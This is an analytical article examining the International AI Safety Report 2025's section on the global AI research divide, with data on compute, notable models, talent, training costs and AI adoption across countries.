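# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on the global divide in AI research and computing power

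## What is the report, and what does it say about the AI research divide?

Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) surveys the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the systems behind ChatGPT. A short section, 2.3.2, describes a gap between countries that the report calls the "AI R&D divide", or AI research divide. Companies and universities in a few places, above all the United States and China, do most of the research and development behind such systems, and most of the world does very little. The report warns that this could leave many countries dependent on a few others and make the world more unequal.

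### Origin, authors and limits

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, according to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page where Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the report. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to produce the report, with a secretariat at the UK AI Safety Institute. An interim version, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The full report was ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

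Bengio chaired the group of 96 experts who contributed to the report, about thirty of whom wrote it. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated the members of an advisory panel, which gave feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text. Companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic reviewed it, though DSIT states that neither industry nor government influenced the content.

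Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines all had nominees on the advisory panel, but the institutions listed beside the writers' names are almost all in North America and Europe. The people who drafted section 2.3.2, which covers the divide, mostly worked on the richer side of it.

Writing ended on 5 December 2024. In a note added before publication, Bengio mentioned R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost of running models that use extra computation to reason. The writers had already finished Section 2.3.2, which relies heavily on rising costs.

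The report covers the risks of AI but not its benefits, so it leaves out whatever a poor country might gain from using cheap foreign models. The section on the research divide describes the obstacles that governments face but, like the rest of the report, recommends no policies.

### What the terms mean

The International AI Safety Report 2025 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are broad social risks that come from the widespread use of AI rather than from what any single model can do. The six systemic risks are disruption of labour markets, the AI research divide, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The research divide, which concerns the small number of countries where the dominant AI companies work, is closely related to market concentration, which concerns the small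 number of those companies.

Section 2.3.2 opens with definitions. The *digital divide* is the disparity between regions or groups of people in access to information and communication technology, particularly the internet. The *AI R&D divide* is the "disparity in AI research and development across different geographic regions", which the report attributes to factors including the unequal distribution of computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. *Digital infrastructure* means the basic services and facilities that digital technologies need to work: hardware, software, networks, data centres and communication systems.

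A government could narrow the digital divide by connecting every village to the internet, even if nobody in the country trained a large model. Neither definition covers the adoption gap, the difference between countries in how much people use AI. A country where most office workers use an American chatbot every day has little or no adoption problem, but it may still have no AI research.

The definition of the research divide also includes a claim about what causes it, so a reader who accepts the definition has already accepted that unequal computing power explains unequal research. That is an empirical question, as is how much of the gap computing power explains.

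### The argument of section 2.3.2

The writers start from concentration. Large companies in countries with strong digital infrastructure lead the field, and more than half of the notable models of 2023 came from the United States. (A notable model is one that a tracking project counts as significant.)

The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls the rising cost of development "the main reason" for the divide. Building an advanced model now takes very large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, software and data centres used to train and run AI models. Universities and most companies cannot afford it, especially in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Competition for talent also widens the divide, since the US and China spend heavily on recruiting and keeping skilled researchers, and students from elsewhere often depend on institutions in those two countries to advance their careers.

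Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model tend to build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of those models come from the leading countries. The report warns that this makes researchers elsewhere dependent on those countries and could widen existing inequalities between countries.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 defines the AI research divide as a gap between regions, but it describes unequal access to compute as "most apparent" between large AI companies and academic laboratories. Bengio's interim report called that second gap the "compute divide", and it affects professors at American universities too. To infer a gap between countries from it, one has to add that the companies able to pay for compute are nearly all in a few countries. The 2025 report asserts something close to this when it states, without citing a source,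 that no company in the countries concerned could afford to develop general-purpose AI alone. The assertion is plausible and can be tested with figures on where models and chips are, but not by comparing companies with universities.

The split by income is also rough. When the report came out, the World Bank classed China, one of the two leaders, as a middle-income country. So national income can't fully explain the divide, and the size of a country's technology companies and its government's spending choices must matter too.

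The International AI Safety Report 2025 says flatly that "Attempts at closing the AI R&D divide have not been successful." These attempts include widening access to compute, training people in low- and middle-income countries, and openly releasing prominent models. But the report adds that such efforts will need considerable money and time, which suggests that they have not succeeded yet rather than that they have failed. It also reports a lack of evidence on whether such measures work at all. Without that evidence, the section supports only the weaker claim that the divide remains, not that the measures have had no effect.

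The International AI Safety Report 2025 says in the summary of its section on the AI research divide that the divide "might widen further", and in the body that further widening is "likely". It bases this on the cost of training the best models, which has multiplied year after year, and on competition among several rich countries and China for the same researchers. It also cites evidence on the other side, chiefly the rapid growth of India's skilled AI workforce.

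Much of the rest of the report's discussion of the divide covers missing evidence. The report says there is no known evidence that training programmes lead to significant models from low- and middle-income countries. It is also unclear whether new data centres would attract skilled people or sit unused for lack of them. Even the size of the divide is uncertain, because the usual measures count papers in leading journals and conferences, which publish in English. Visa rules and fees keep some qualified researchers out of those venues, so the counts probably make the gap in research look larger than it is. They have less bearing on who trains the largest models. The research divide also overlaps with the older digital divide, and the report says this makes it hard to separate the effect of general-purpose AI from the effects of poor electricity supply and slow internet.

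### A more cautious summary and an earlier draft

The executive summary of the 2025 report describes the divide more mildly than the full text. In the summary, the divide "has many causes", several of which are not unique to AI, and stems "in significant part" from unequal access to very expensive compute. It could increase dependence on a small set of countries, but only "some experts" expect it to contribute to inequality. Section 2.3.2 presents that contribution as a possibility, without indicating who holds or doubts this view. The summary's paragraph on the divide does not assess remedies, and the list of key findings at the front of the report omits the divide.

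The milder wording is also older. In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio and 75 experts described the divide as "multicausal" and related only "in part" to limited computing power in low-income countries. Eight months later, the new summary called compute a significant part of the explanation, and the new section made it, through its cost, the main reason. The writers justify the firmer tone with newly published research on rising development costs, the concentration of talent and the centralisation of computing resources. That research is good evidence that costs are rising, but it does not rank cost against the other causes. The writers are not in a strong position to rank them either, because they cannot separate AI's effects from those of the digital divide. The executive summary therefore fits the evidence on this point better than the section does.

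The interim report's section had a broader title, "Global AI divide", and covered the barriers that stop countries from benefiting from AI, such as weak digital skills, as well as barriers to developing it. It also raised the concern that AI systems used worldwide would mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western corporations, and it linked the divide to supply chains and the climate. Section 2.3.2 omits most of this and adds definitions, a judgement on remedies, a forecast that the divide will widen further, and a discussion of missing evidence. Its topic is narrower and clearer, but it gives little attention to who benefits from AI.

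Chinasa Okolo, a member of the writing group for both versions, made a firmer prediction than either version of the report contains. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, a commentary on the interim report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Okolo (2024) wrote that countries outside the West and China "will" have less agency over AI and reap fewer benefits from it. Okolo argued that the divide stands to compound existing disparities unless there are deliberate efforts to share the benefits. The prediction is therefore conditional on policy, on which the report takes no position in either version.

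### The 2026 edition and the UN panel

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and has no section on the divide. It covers two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, down from six in the 2025 report. The writers say that, after consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. For broader concerns they point to other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics dropped since the 2025 report, but does not include the research divide among them.

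This change reflects a different remit, not a finding that the problem had shrunk. The new edition still touches on the subject. Bengio and colleagues describe AI adoption as highly uneven across regions, and in a foreword India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to compute and data essential for the Global South.

They point to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel is to have 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must produce an annual report that assesses existing research on the opportunities,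 risks and impacts of non-military AI without prescribing policy. Because its mandate includes opportunities, the panel can weigh the gains that the safety report sets aside.

Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution created. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The Dialogue's purposes include closing digital divides and building high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries.

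More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. The panel released a first, preliminary report on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a comprehensive one for 2027.

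The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) returns to the subject at some length and broadens it. The panel first defines the "AI divide" as the gap between people or countries that have access to AI and those that do not, then argues that access alone is an inadequate measure. A country also needs infrastructure, the ability to develop and keep talent, and a government that understands AI well enough to regulate it. On this view, a country can have excellent access to foreign models and still lack practical control over their standards and safeguards. The safety report's discussion of the research divide covers infrastructure and talent but barely covers governments' understanding of AI.

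The two bodies agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN panel's 40 members contributed to the 2025 safety report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel. Both reports find AI development concentrated in the same few countries. The support for this finding comes from the data they cite, and the UN panel's report adds less independent support than its 40 members might suggest.

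## How concentrated are AI models, computing power and talent?

The evidence in the safety report's section on the divide varies in quality. Some figures have no reference, some come from company announcements, and several of the cited works measure something other than a gap between countries. Newer data confirm that a few countries dominate AI development, but they also show China closer to the United States than the section implies and weaken the claim that cost is the main cause of the divide.

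### Notable models

Section 2.3.2 gives the American share of notable models in 2023 as 56% but cites no source. The figure most likely comes from the 2024 edition of the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, which the section cites for a claim about university courses. The AI Index takes its counts from Epoch AI, a research group that picks notable models by hand, on criteria such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited.

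The United Nations panel, citing the 2026 AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the US in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The April edition of the Index chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), lists only 50 American and 30 Chinese models, based on a copy of Epoch's list from 12 February. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter now gives 59 and 35, which match the panel's figures. The numbers probably differ because Epoch keeps adding new and old models to its list.

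The American share is 55% on the panel's figures, almost the same as the 56% for 2023. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the list has changed and a model whose authors work in two countries counts once for each, so a one-point difference means nothing. Comparing editions can also produce false trends. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in a year, but Stanford HAI reported that the number of new models fell in every major region in 2025. The 15 presumably comes from an older edition with a less complete list.

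The US and China together account for 88% of the panel's count, leaving 12% for the rest of the world. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's April edition, while universities working alone released one.

### Computing power

Nvidia's H100, one of the most powerful AI chips on the market when the safety report came out, cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, according to the report's section on the global divide, which gives no source for the price. Developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of such chips to train a leading model, and 10,000 would have cost $200 million to $300 million before networking, buildings and electricity. Developers can rent chips or reuse them for the next model, so this total is closer to the cost of entering the field than to the cost of training a single model.

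The section also states that the gap in access to compute has widened, and cites two works. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) compares companies with universities. Teleanu and Kurbalija's *Stronger Digital Voices from Africa* (2022) is about African countries' digital diplomacy. Neither is a study of how compute is distributed among countries. A table of estimated H100 shipments from Statista, a commercial data service, is more relevant because it shows that American companies were the major buyers. For data centres, the section relies on announcements by companies and a state governor of investments such as $600 million for a Google site in Nebraska and over $2 billion for a Meta site in Oregon. These show heavy spending by American companies but include no figures for other countries.

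The United Nations panel, drawing on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz and colleagues, reports that in 2025 the US had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These figures leave out clusters that their owners keep secret, so China's share could be larger than it appears. They also reflect where the machines are rather than who uses them. A company in Lagos, for example, can rent time on a cluster in Virginia.

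Counting data centres is much less informative because, as Stanford HAI warns, the counts ignore size and capacity. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the US, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, which would rank China behind two countries with far less AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. The compute that others use is still mostly in the US, if the largest clusters are representative.

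The safety report said that chips designed by the big technology companies might widen access by making those companies less dependent on Nvidia. Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 17.1 million H100s, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of this, and most of the rest came from Google and Amazon. The main alternatives to Nvidia have so far also been American, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips for all three companies.

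### Training costs

According to section 2.3.2, the cost of training the most advanced models has grown two to three times a year over eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. Because this growth compounds, the difference between doubling and tripling quickly becomes large. From a hypothetical $100 million in 2024, the cost of a leading model would reach $800 million in 2027 if it doubled every year and $2.7 billion if it tripled. Growth of about 2.15 times a year would be enough to reach $1 billion by then.

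The forecast applies only to the most expensive models. A chart in the safety report, taken from the 2024 AI Index, puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.3 million in 2020 and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million in 2023. But the same chart puts the cost of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, at about $3.9 million, which is less than GPT-3 and about a fiftieth of the cost of Gemini Ultra.

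The section adds that AI development uses more and more electricity. It cites *Power Hungry Processing* by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024), which is mainly about the energy that models use after release, so it only weakly supports the claim about development.

### Researchers

The safety report's evidence on talent is the oldest. The report says that the US has the largest share of elite AI researchers and is their top destination, citing *Skilled and Mobile* by Zwetsloot and colleagues, a survey of researchers' immigration preferences published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Its evidence that rich countries are recruiting harder includes American and British government websites aimed at foreign AI workers, which show that the two governments wanted more of these workers but not whether more came. The report also notes that universities in Britain, the US and Canada offer the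 vast majority of AI courses taught in English, though the same would be true of most subjects.

The main sign of progress in poorer countries is a 263% rise since 2016 in the share of India's workforce made up of AI talent, according to another Statista table. A rise of that size would take a country from 1 AI worker in every 1,000 to 3.6. The figure doesn't show how many of these workers do research.

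For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the US, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, using data from the company Zeki. The US is far ahead of every other country in the data, but China, the other leader in AI, is not included, so the data can't be used to determine which of the two has more researchers. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore are well ahead of the US.

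The flow of researchers has changed more than the total. In Stanford HAI's data, the net inflow to the US (arrivals minus departures) fell by 92% between its peak in 2022 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the country. If the underlying data are net figures, part of that drop could be due to people leaving. Few established researchers from China have left. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in late 2025. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities.

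China publishes the most AI papers. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, a 2025 study, attributes 36% of that year's AI publications to China, 12% to the US and about 10% to India. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, but China also does well on stricter measures. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that mainland China and Hong Kong had over half the papers at a global AI conference, compared with about 32% for the US. The safety report was right to name China and the US as the centres of AI research, but it should have qualified its account of American dominance in talent more.

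### Is rising cost the main cause?

If cost is the main cause of the divide, countries with more computing power should produce more of the models that need a lot of it, and research that needs less should be spread more widely. The 2025 figures fit this pattern for most of the world, but less well for China.

| Share of world total, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
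| Compute in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable models | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| AI publications | 12% | 36% | 52% |

Researchers outside the two leading countries write about half of all AI papers, many of which need little compute. Yet they produce only 12% of notable models, close to their 10% share of compute. These figures support the safety report's claim better than anything cited in its section on the divide. But they show only a correlation, since companies build clusters where they already have engineers and investors. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which leading companies attract talent, then funding, then more talent. If so, it may be impossible to rank cost against the other causes.

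China has a fifth as much computing power in these clusters as the US, but more than half as many notable models. The gap in private AI investment is larger. The Next Web reports $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures exclude government money, so the ratio for total investment is probably smaller. Even so, Stanford HAI found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

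DeepSeek's R1, the best-known example of a cheaper model catching up, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Stanford HAI estimates that training V3 emitted about 597 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 8,930 tons for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is only a rough guide to how much less computation V3 used. Emissions also depend on the chips and the source of electricity, so the difference in computation may have been less than fifteenfold.

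Better algorithms and data make such savings possible by letting developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these gains, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, and with constant chip prices, matching a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $17 million in 2025, $3 million in 2026 and less than $0.5 million in 2027. Over the same three years, the cost of a leading model would rise to between $0.8 billion and $2.7 billion at the safety report's growth rates. The sixfold figure is uncertain. Such an estimate comes out too high if it includes early models whose makers used far more compute than they needed, because later developers can easily match those models with much less.

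Leading models may need less computation than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for plans to slow the spread of advanced AI by monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most".

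But 10^26 operations is still a lot. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If developers achieve 40% of that in practice, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to finish, and the chips alone would cost $200 million to $300 million at the 2024 price. This calculation also leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run. This may be why Kaplan, while crediting algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

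Cheaper training therefore helps other developers reach the level that the leaders had a year or two earlier. It does much less to help them catch up, because the leaders can use the same improvements on far more chips. The leaders may even gain more from these improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. These runs were tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain how far the pattern holds for newer improvements. If it holds, groups that can afford only small training runs benefit least from better algorithms.

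The groups that have gained most so far, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, already had strong engineers and a good supply of chips. In the US, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and, according to Stanford HAI, performs comparably on several benchmarks. On one mathematics test, though, the Olmo 3 family scored 78%, at least 13 points below the other models Stanford HAI compared.

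India has not yet seen a similar benefit in training notable models. It has the second-largest group of AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data and produces about a tenth of the world's AI papers. Yet it does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models by country for 2025, which covers selected places and includes several with only one model. Many skilled people and several years of falling costs have not been enough to make India a leading developer, which suggests that access to compute and the money to pay for it still matter a great deal.

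## How could the divide widen inequality between countries?

The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes two ways in which AI could leave poorer countries further behind. The first is through research (Section 2.3.2). Countries that develop little AI depend on foreign models, lose researchers to the leading countries and do much of the industry's low-paid work. The second is through use (Section 2.3.1, on labour markets). Rich countries adopt AI sooner, which attracts investment, and companies stop sending service jobs abroad. If incomes depend mainly on use, the research divide may do less harm than the report suggests.

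### Dependence on foreign models

Besides building on foreign models, researchers in LMICs often rely on foreign partners for computing time and for publication in leading venues, according to section 2.3.2. The models and cloud services they use typically carry copyright and privacy restrictions. This dependence is easy to observe, but how much it disadvantages them is much less clear. The United Nations panel warns that dominant suppliers could charge high prices and that providers of computing power could gain leverage by threatening to withdraw it. So far, however, the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

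There is better evidence of harm from weak performance in some languages. The safety report says that models often miss the grammar, tones and scripts of languages that are rare in their training data. However, the study it cites for this, by Ghosh and Caliskan, covers only gender bias in ChatGPT's translations involving Bengali and five other languages. The UN panel makes the broader point that developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although over 1,000 have the data and digital foundations needed for inclusion. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so speakers of those languages get weaker protection as well as worse answers.

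Poor performance in some languages may also discourage use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* shows lower use in countries where such languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for national income and internet access. In early 2026, AI use in Asia grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft (2026) attributes part of Asia's growth to better performance in Asian languages. Foreign developers can evidently narrow the language gap without any change in where research happens, but they have less commercial reason to do so for Malawi than for Japan.

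The safety report also predicts that researchers will keep moving to countries that already have an AI industry, depriving the countries they leave of their skills. But the net inflow of researchers to the US has fallen sharply since 2022. The US figures don't show how many of those who no longer go there are staying at home and how many are choosing other rich countries, so the continuing loss of talent from LMICs is more a projection than an observation.

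*Ghost work* is the mostly hidden labour that supports the development and use of AI, such as labelling images, rating a chatbot's answers or screening out violent material. Companies outsource much of it to low- and middle-income countries. The safety report describes short contracts with few protections, erratic schedules, heavy workloads and exposure to graphic content that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. Platforms also move between countries in search of cheaper labour. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on interviews with data annotators in India. Studies like this document conditions in particular workplaces but don't show how common those conditions are. The World Bank reports that some Kenyan gig workers who labelled data for leading models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

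These conditions do not by themselves widen the gap between countries. Ghost work brings in foreign income, and the safety report acknowledges that it can give people opportunities. Ghost work shows how unequally the AI industry divides its gains, but not whether poorer countries are falling further behind.

The safety report also offers little evidence that weak research leads to lower national income. The World Bank points out that the countries that benefited most from steam power, electricity and computers were those that had built the necessary foundations and moved quickly to develop applications, and that these were not always the countries that invented the technologies.

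### Higher wages and the flow of capital

According to section 2.3.1, high-income countries will probably gain from AI sooner because they have more of the office jobs it affects most, better infrastructure and more skilled workers. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Automation could therefore raise productivity more in high-income countries, but it could also eliminate a larger share of jobs there.

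For the claim that investment would follow, the safety report cites Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their argument is a mathematical model of two regions, one rich and one poor. Each region produces goods with labour, traditional capital such as buildings and machinery, and "robots", by which the economists mean any new technology, including AI, that replaces workers. Output in each region is

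Y = A × K^0.35 × M^0.65

where A is the region's general productivity, K is its traditional capital and M is a mixture of labour and robots. In the basic version the regions differ only in A, which the economists set so that the rich region has 15 times the income per person of the poor one, about the gap between the US and low-income countries. Workers cannot move between regions, but money can. The "AI revolution" is a doubling of the robots' productivity, and it happens in both regions at the same time.

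The results depend on a number called σ (sigma), which measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of robots, firms use about σ% more robots per worker. It follows that

robots per worker, rich ÷ poor = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

If wages are 10 times as high in the rich region, it has 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, 100 times as many when σ is 2, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. When σ is 1, robots account for the same share of income in both regions, and the doubling raises output by the same percentage in each. When σ is higher, firms in the rich region already rely more on robots because wages there are higher, so they gain more when robots improve. When σ is 3, income per person eventually rises by about 39% in the rich region and by less in the poor region.

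Capital makes the transition harder because robots and machinery are now most profitable in the rich region, so people in the poor region invest there instead of at home. With σ at 3, the poor region's output falls for a time in absolute terms. Its investors earn interest, and the region ends up consuming more than it produces. Closing the border to capital would prevent most of the fall in output, but the region would lose nearly all of that extra consumption.

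Alonso and colleagues then add trade, two kinds of goods and two kinds of workers to their model, and assume that robots replace only unskilled workers. Goods that need a lot of unskilled labour become cheaper. Because the poor region specialises in these goods, it can end up permanently poorer than before. They note in a footnote that this price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. Today's generative AI mainly does cognitive work, so the effect might currently favour poorer countries, though better physical robots could change that.

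The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020) says its results "critically depend on whether robots indeed substitute for workers". Its evidence comes from factory robots. Across 43 countries in 2010, a country with 1% higher wages had about 1.65% more robots per worker. The article takes this as a rough sign, not a rigorous estimate, that σ lies between 1.5 and 3. Chatbots may not replace office workers as readily as welding robots replace welders.

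The model also fits the safety report's argument less well than the citation implies. The report says that capital could flow to rich countries if their companies are the ones using the most advanced AI. In the model, both regions get the same AI at the same time, and the rich region pulls ahead because its wages are higher. If the model is right, closing the research divide or the adoption gap would not prevent divergence unless poorer countries also raised their general productivity and skills.

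Newer IMF models include differences in readiness. Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that advanced economies tend to adopt AI first, while poorer ones wait and face a higher cost of capital. The resulting divergence is temporary but could last a long time. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, conclude that differences in growth would probably persist even if poorer countries became better prepared and gained more access to data and technology.

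In the most optimistic scenario that the World Bank reports for the 2020s, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their populations also grow faster, so their lead in growth of income per person would be even smaller.

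These effects are all projections, and the evidence from actual investment is mixed. The largest American technology companies expected to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. But developing countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, and they have attracted investment in electronics and semiconductors. None of the five main exporters that the World Bank names is a low-income country.

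### Outsourced jobs and productivity

Section 2.3.1 also warns that companies in rich countries may automate work they now send abroad, such as customer service and copywriting. Some of this has begun. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell 39% in 2025, especially in occupations where AI can easily replace workers. In India, generative AI reduced monthly job postings in the most exposed white-collar occupations, and entry-level workers suffered most.

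That evidence comes from one platform, however, and may not hold for the whole industry. Of the other studies the World Bank cites, some suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds that South Asian industries exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships. Some jobs have been lost, but the loss of outsourcing as a way for countries to grow richer is still a forecast.

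The safety report cites three experiments as evidence against this. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, and the most experienced gained little. But countries that do outsourced work fear losing these jobs, and if each agent resolves 14% more problems, a company with the same number of problems needs about 12% fewer agents.

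Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a WhatsApp adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4 or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference on average to revenue and profit, but access to it had widened the gap between Kenyan businesses. Those that had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because their owners asked for help with harder problems.

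In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and did better work. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as skilled ones. Of the three experiments, only this one bears directly on the research divide, because it gives a rough estimate of how much longer work takes with a weaker model. At that rate, a translator whose model was trained with a hundredth of the computation would take between a quarter and a third longer.

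A more recent study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), also found gains in Kenya. It compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who could not. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI also helped run the study. Even so, Kenyan clinicians apparently did better work with a model trained by an American company.

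### The adoption gap

Such gains can reach only people who use AI. In April 2025, the latest month with figures by income group, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures leave out people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations is larger. They also leave out Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek, so they probably understate AI use in middle-income countries.

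Microsoft publishes newer estimates of the share of working-age people who used generative AI in each period, with separate figures for a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
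|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but use has grown at almost the same rate in the North and the South, so the ratio between them has barely changed. Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own platforms, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

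Among businesses, the gap between countries depends on how firms use AI. In a 2026 World Bank survey, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the US. The World Bank reports that 23% of formal firms of all sizes in India and 43% in the US use some form of AI, with a wider gap for advanced uses. The six-country survey left out firms with fewer than five workers, although more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

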